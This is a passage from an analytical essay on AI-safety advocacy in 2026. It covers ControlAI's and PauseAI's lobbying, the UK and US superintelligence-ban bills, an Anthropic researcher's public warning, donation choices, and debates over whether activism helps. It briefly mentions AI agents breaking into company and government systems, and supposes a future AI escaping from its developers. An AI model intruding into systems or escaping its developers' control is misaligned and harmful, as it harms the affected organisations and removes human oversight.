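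The government then tabled its own amendment to the same bill on 19 October, to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. ControlAI's supporters had spent months asking for action on this bill, so they may deserve some credit. But AI agents had also broken into company and government systems that year, which gave ministers a reason to act even without lobbying.

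Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. This was a stronger commitment than the original statement, because the signatories endorsed a ban. Sobel had used a procedure that lets an MP with no government post propose a law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, and the government said this one was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's first full debate was due on 13 November.

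The subject also reached the main Commons chamber, where Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, planned to use a debate on 19 November to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Two years earlier ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts, and now MPs from several parties were arguing for its ideas. Yet Britain still had no law against superintelligence, and Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

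ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, but ministers control most legislation. The evaluators found records of 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. These figures suggest that ministers hear far more from the industry than from its critics, although meeting companies is a normal part of a minister's job and the figures don't show what anyone said.

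### PauseAI's march and its lobbying

PauseAI has fewer measurable results, partly because it does more of its work through volunteers and in public. In late February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. The march was the largest AI protest Britain had seen, though it was small for a London protest.

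Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than extinction risk, and talked to Transformer about data centres, water use and the threat to artists' work. A broad coalition brings bigger crowds, which the Tea Party research suggests can matter, but it also lets politicians choose which demands to meet. For example, a government could respond to this march with new copyright rules and do nothing about superintelligence.

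PauseAI US held a conference in Washington called PauseCon 2026, which combined training, a protest and meetings with congressional offices. The organisers arranged meetings for at least sixty volunteers, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska. The volunteers asked members of Congress to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction and to support an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. More modestly, they also asked them to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator that had stalled in committee.

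Participants found the meetings hard to judge. Staff asked good questions, but being polite to visitors is part of their job. The protest at the Capitol drew little attention from passers-by. One local organiser described following up with a representative's office for weeks until it "got on board", but no public vote or statement confirmed the change. This account and the story of the congresswoman who said she was rethinking her position on AI are promising anecdotes. For stronger evidence, PauseAI could record each legislator's public position before the meetings and check it again some months later.

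### Coxon's resignation and the response in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He had given up a stake in the company to speak out. Several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

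Their proposals varied. Lieu promoted a bill, written with a Republican, that would require AI developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee on AI. Others wanted Congress to move slowly. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Volunteers therefore have reason to find out what a legislator already thinks before starting a conversation with the risk of human extinction.

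The Republican leaders of the House showed little urgency. *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) reported that a letter asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess. Instead, the House left early and planned to return only after the November elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It has four main parts:

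- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has safety rules in place
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a policy of seeking international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than most campaigners do. It covers any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban could therefore apply to an AI only as capable as a person, whereas ControlAI's definitions require something far more powerful. In practice, this puts the bill close to PauseAI's position as well as ControlAI's.

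Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting without their companies' backing, endorsed Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### Insiders' warnings or earlier advocacy?

Sanders was already planning a ban before Coxon's post, so the post did not produce the Sanders-Casar bill. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) links to an Axios report on the planned ban from 3 September, five days before the post. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published the day Coxon posted, already described bills in both the United States and Britain. The Future of Life Institute also gave the idea a platform on 15 September, when it hosted an event at which Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former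 adviser to President Trump, both demanded tighter control of AI.

The insiders seem to explain the sudden rise in attention better than constituents' messages do. ControlAI's supporters had sent well over 100,000 messages by January without a visible reaction on this scale, but dozens of members spoke up within three days of the post. Coxon had given up money to issue the warning, and colleagues still at the company confirmed it, which is a kind of evidence constituents can't offer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that AI researchers may use a 10% chance of catastrophe as shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders treat it like a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

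Earlier campaigning may have made members readier to respond. By March ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, some of which might otherwise have dismissed Coxon as a crank. Comparing these offices with similar ones that ControlAI had not briefed would help to test this, although it probably found it easier to meet members who were already sympathetic. The hacking incidents earlier in the year may also have had this effect. On the available evidence, insiders account for much of the timing of the response, and how much difference the advocates made is unknown.

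Public pressure in September is also hard to measure. The calling service 5 Calls offered a script in support of the bill in *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, but the page doesn't give the number of calls. On Resistbot, one petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had 1,309 signers, nearly all of whom had signed within a week. A second, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, had 645. Both date from 10 September, and the second begins with the warnings from Anthropic, so at least some of the public pressure was a response to the insiders.

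### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The firm expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favour AI safety did well, and those funded by the AI industry did poorly.

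The Sanders-Casar bill had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it and collect co-sponsors again. A Democratic majority makes a hearing or a committee vote more likely, since Democrats will choose the committee chairs. Several Democrats said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won.

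That does not mean they will support a ban. The Democrats who spoke up in September backed many different measures, and their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had not yet decided whether to support even the proposed AI committee. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. President Trump could veto whatever passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Hearings, a select committee or a narrower measure such as Lieu's shutdown bill therefore look more achievable in 2027 than a ban on superintelligence.

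## Donating, and the objection that activism is a distraction

The new Congress gives campaigners a reason to write letters in 2027, but a person with a free evening or a few hundred dollars could use either for something else. The main options for donors are advocacy groups, technical research on making AI safe, policy institutes that design rules but do little campaigning, and election campaigns.

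### Choosing where to give

Donors who don't want to compare organisations can leave the choice to someone else. For people with up to $1,000 to give and less than an hour to decide, *Donation guide* (2025), written for AI safety donors, suggests a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose grantmakers pick the projects. It also suggests a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who directs the money. The winner then directs a large enough sum to make careful research worthwhile. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes another such fund, which in six months put more than $1 million into reducing the risks of advanced AI.

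It is unclear how much the field needs small donations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021 while helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder. By 2025 the fund had more good applicants than it could support. But in 2026 some people in the field thought grantmakers were struggling to spend the money they already had, at least on research. Anthropic's stock market listing that November may bring in much more if employees donate some of their new wealth.

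The value of a small donation depends on its counterfactual effect, meaning what happens that wouldn't have happened without it. If a foundation would have covered a research group's costs anyway, a $200 donation mostly saves the foundation $200. A small gift does more when it pays for something that large funders can't or won't support.

In the United States, that often means political work. American charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, can do only limited lobbying and cannot back candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations face extra paperwork when they fund these groups, and some other large funders worry about their reputations. Individuals have neither problem, and the lost deduction on a $100 gift is small.

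Even so, some political groups need money more than others. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists the position of several before 2026:

| Group | Funding position |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Large grants from Open Philanthropy, so less need |
| Future of Life Institute | Very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin |
| Encode | Fairly large grant, but still seeking money |
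| AI Policy Network | Seeking money, though it later had most of its 2026 budget |
| Secure AI Project | Seeking money for 2026 and 2027, and keen to have small donors |
| CAIS Action Fund | Seeking money |
| PauseAI US | Seeking money |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, favoured the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project from this list. He thought that donations to some politicians and political action committees (PACs, which raise money for elections) were about five times as effective as donations to the best of these groups, but he did not publish the calculation. He offered advice on these political donations to US permanent residents giving at least $20,000. Smaller gifts can be useful too, because legal caps on contributions mean that candidates need many donors. Recipients must publicly disclose larger gifts, and the next congressional elections are not until 2028.

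### Is advocacy the best use of money?

lgonza and a co-author, who evaluated ControlAI's British campaign, concluded that funding its work with lawmakers is likely to be "among the most cost-effective interventions" against extinction risk. Their evidence is the speed at which ControlAI recruited politicians compared with eight other campaigns. They compared numbers of staff, not budgets, and did not estimate how much a signature reduces the risk or what the same money would achieve in research. So the evaluation supports a claim that ControlAI is efficient at collecting signatures, but not the larger one. Most non-experts couldn't act on it with money anyway, because in 2026 ControlAI was accepting only donations of $100,000 or more.

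Michael Dickens's cost model put the price of changing a vote in Congress at $58 million. According to *Writing your representatives*, Dickens would probably pay that much for a federal version of recent AI safety laws in California and New York, and would rather spend $30 million on one than on more alignment research. The model's price for a California law is $3.1 million, which Dickens considers a very good deal.

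These cost estimates rest on Bergan's two small experiments. Dickens admits in a footnote to never having calculated what alignment research achieves, but says it "just seems true" that passing a bill is worth more. Dickens has also called the state laws far too weak to prevent extinction, so much of a federal version's value would have to come from making stronger laws easier to pass. The model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, so a donor could not buy this result by spending $58 million on letters. Dickens guesses that letter-writing is probably not the best kind of political action.

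### Objections to a pause

Some critics of AI activism oppose a pause no matter who campaigns for it, while others distrust particular groups or doubt that the public should be involved.

Many think a pause won't happen. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd considers a significant slowdown unlikely for now and doubts that a complete and indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable. Dickens doesn't expect a pause either, but still wants one and thinks every other plan for avoiding extinction is worse.

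Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still wants people to prepare for a shorter slowdown. Political support could rise suddenly, for example after an AI escaped from its developers, and governments would then need a plan and a way to verify that other countries were complying. He thinks one extra year at the point when AI begins to speed up its own development could reduce the risk significantly while delaying the benefits only a little.

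PauseAI argues that politicians won't act without public pressure. It says a member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed but could not act without public support. That is one politician's explanation, and she may have given it out of politeness. Campaigning can still be worthwhile when the chance of success is low, but its value depends on how much it raises that chance, which nobody has measured.

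A different worry is that a pause would backfire. If governments limited the computing power used for training, researchers would have more reason to make training efficient. Small groups might then build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, after large companies had stopped building systems that could help defend against it. Supporters can reply that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make training cheaper, so a pause might not add much incentive. ControlAI's proposed ban on dangerous capabilities would also apply regardless of how much computing power they needed. That ban would be difficult to enforce against small groups, so the objection somewhat weakens the case for ControlAI's plan, but it is a stronger objection to limiting only large training runs.

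A pause would also delay AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Whether it is worth that delay depends partly on how much risk a person will accept. In an EA Forum discussion before GPT-5 came out, a PauseAI supporter was willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new generation of model, which is still 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A sceptic in a similar discussion would have supported a pause only if the total chance of catastrophe from AI was above one in three, with some caveats. People with such different thresholds could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about pausing it.

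### Do activists damage the cause?

AI safety advocates have mostly tried to influence policy from the inside, and some of them fear that protesters will undermine that work. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

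The November 2025 threat linked to a Stop AI member shows how this can happen. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but Transformer's article still went straight from the threat to the pitfalls of building any activist movement around AI safety. The incident is a reason to choose a group carefully, but a weak reason not to write to an MP.

Some complaints concern a single organisation. A commenter on Dickens's *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) said that PauseAI had made confident claims that would put off people who knew about cybersecurity. The commenter thought that donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good because it couldn't avoid actions that might backfire. They preferred the international PauseAI, whose leaders had corrected the claims when challenged. Dickens reached the opposite conclusion and planned to give PauseAI US $40,000 in late 2025, because it was small,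 large grantmakers didn't support it, and almost nobody else was organising American protests or letter-writing campaigns about AI.

Even experts can lose credibility by making this prediction, as Coxon did with one senior Democrat, and a non-expert is unlikely to be received better. But the same Democrat told Solender that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, and supported creating a select committee. A legislator who rejects the prediction can still want to act, so it makes sense to ask for something a sceptic could support.

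Defenders of public campaigning reply that policies won through insider influence have been fragile. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included transparency rules, but President Trump cancelled it. Safety advocates also got testing requirements into the European Union's AI Act, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the law. Public support might have made these measures harder to undo.

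Confrontational protest can help more moderate groups. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and judged its campaign a failure. According to Transformer, the research group Social Change Lab credits the campaign with greatly raising the issue's profile, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. This is one case, and the changes might have come anyway. Cathy Rogers, who worked on Social Change Lab's report about AI, warns that confrontational protest can also hurt moderate groups, especially if protesters turn violent. Wasow's research on the 1960s is consistent with her warning.

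Polarisation may be harder to reverse than the damage from a bad headline. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the movement must avoid the partisan divide that developed over climate change "at all costs". Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that attitudes to AI had already shifted along party lines since late 2024. Campaigners probably didn't cause much of this shift, but they could make it worse by treating AI safety as one party's cause.

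### Should people retrain instead?

Todd recommends a job in the field first, and advocacy, donating and building skills for people who don't want to change jobs yet. This is partly because a few thousand people work full-time on reducing the risks, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed up AI. Someone who can fill one of the scarce roles, such as a government post that requires technical knowledge, may well achieve more there than by volunteering.

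That advice doesn't help most non-experts, and even people with relevant experience can struggle to find a role. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote on the EA Forum that they had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in six to twelve months of looking. PauseAI also argues that research careers started now will produce results too late. Todd's own priorities include advocacy, in the form of mass communication and outreach to policymakers.

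The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because a five-minute email doesn't get in the way of retraining. Running a local group for two years might, and people choosing between the two could apply for some jobs first and see how far they get.

### Is extinction the wrong opening message?

Even people who favour public campaigning disagree about whether to start with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last overall. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six themes.

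Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. A 2026 Social Change Lab trial with 3,467 British adults reportedly found a similar pattern, with extinction scoring 14 on its index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for jobs and 100 for environmental harms.

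The American test ranked messages only against one another, so the one that came last could still move some people to act. It also relied on people's answers about taking action instead of observing what they did. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Making a danger personal can also backfire, as it did in Levine and Kline's climate emails.

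The Seismic Foundation's paper does not support a more dramatic claim that has circulated on the EA Forum, that the foundation found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, ran its five-country survey once, in June 2025, so the survey could not have measured a two-year fall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern as "holding steady" at about 60% in various polls. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about losing control of AI that summer.

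Polls about AI in general don't suggest that people are becoming less worried either. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025), found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In August 2026 a Rutgers University poll found that half of Americans were worried about AI and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share who were angry had risen from 19% to 30% since late 2024. The poll was finished before Coxon's warning that September, so it can't show whether the warning changed opinion.

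People can worry about AI without making it a political priority. In Seismic's survey, they ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. That is a good reason for campaigners to talk to the public about jobs or children, but not necessarily a reason to do the same with legislators, since ControlAI recruited more than 100 British politicians with a message about extinction.

Campaigns that start with another subject can also attract allies who want something else. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the broad alliance that fought the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. He argues that most of its members, including child safety groups and unions, would never accept Congress overriding state laws in exchange for narrow AI safety rules. Campaigners who begin with jobs will therefore need to explain why they also want limits on superintelligence, or they may end up with a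 job-protection law that does nothing to limit it.

### Does the alarm distract from present harms?

Other critics think the alarm is harmful. A week after Coxon's warning, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that mass panic makes good policy harder and that the government could use existing laws. They suspected that AI companies, which were spending heavily, had financial reasons to want a slowdown. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the largest companies coordinate to slow down, which Wimbish and Dayen saw as a step towards a cartel.

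Their suspicion is reasonable when companies propose to regulate themselves, but less justified when directed at other people. Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic to speak out, and the bill from Sanders and Casar includes severe penalties for companies. Existing laws can deal with many of the harms AI already causes, but no American law forbids building superintelligence. A campaigner could reasonably want regulators to enforce the old laws while Congress considers a new one.

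Some evidence also suggests that talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The Rethink Priorities survey likewise found that people worried about both.

These studies measured public opinion, but legislators have much less time to divide between issues. When the warnings came in September 2026, the House had only four working days scheduled before its election recess, and its leaders planned to spend some of them on a data-centre bill, according to Solender.
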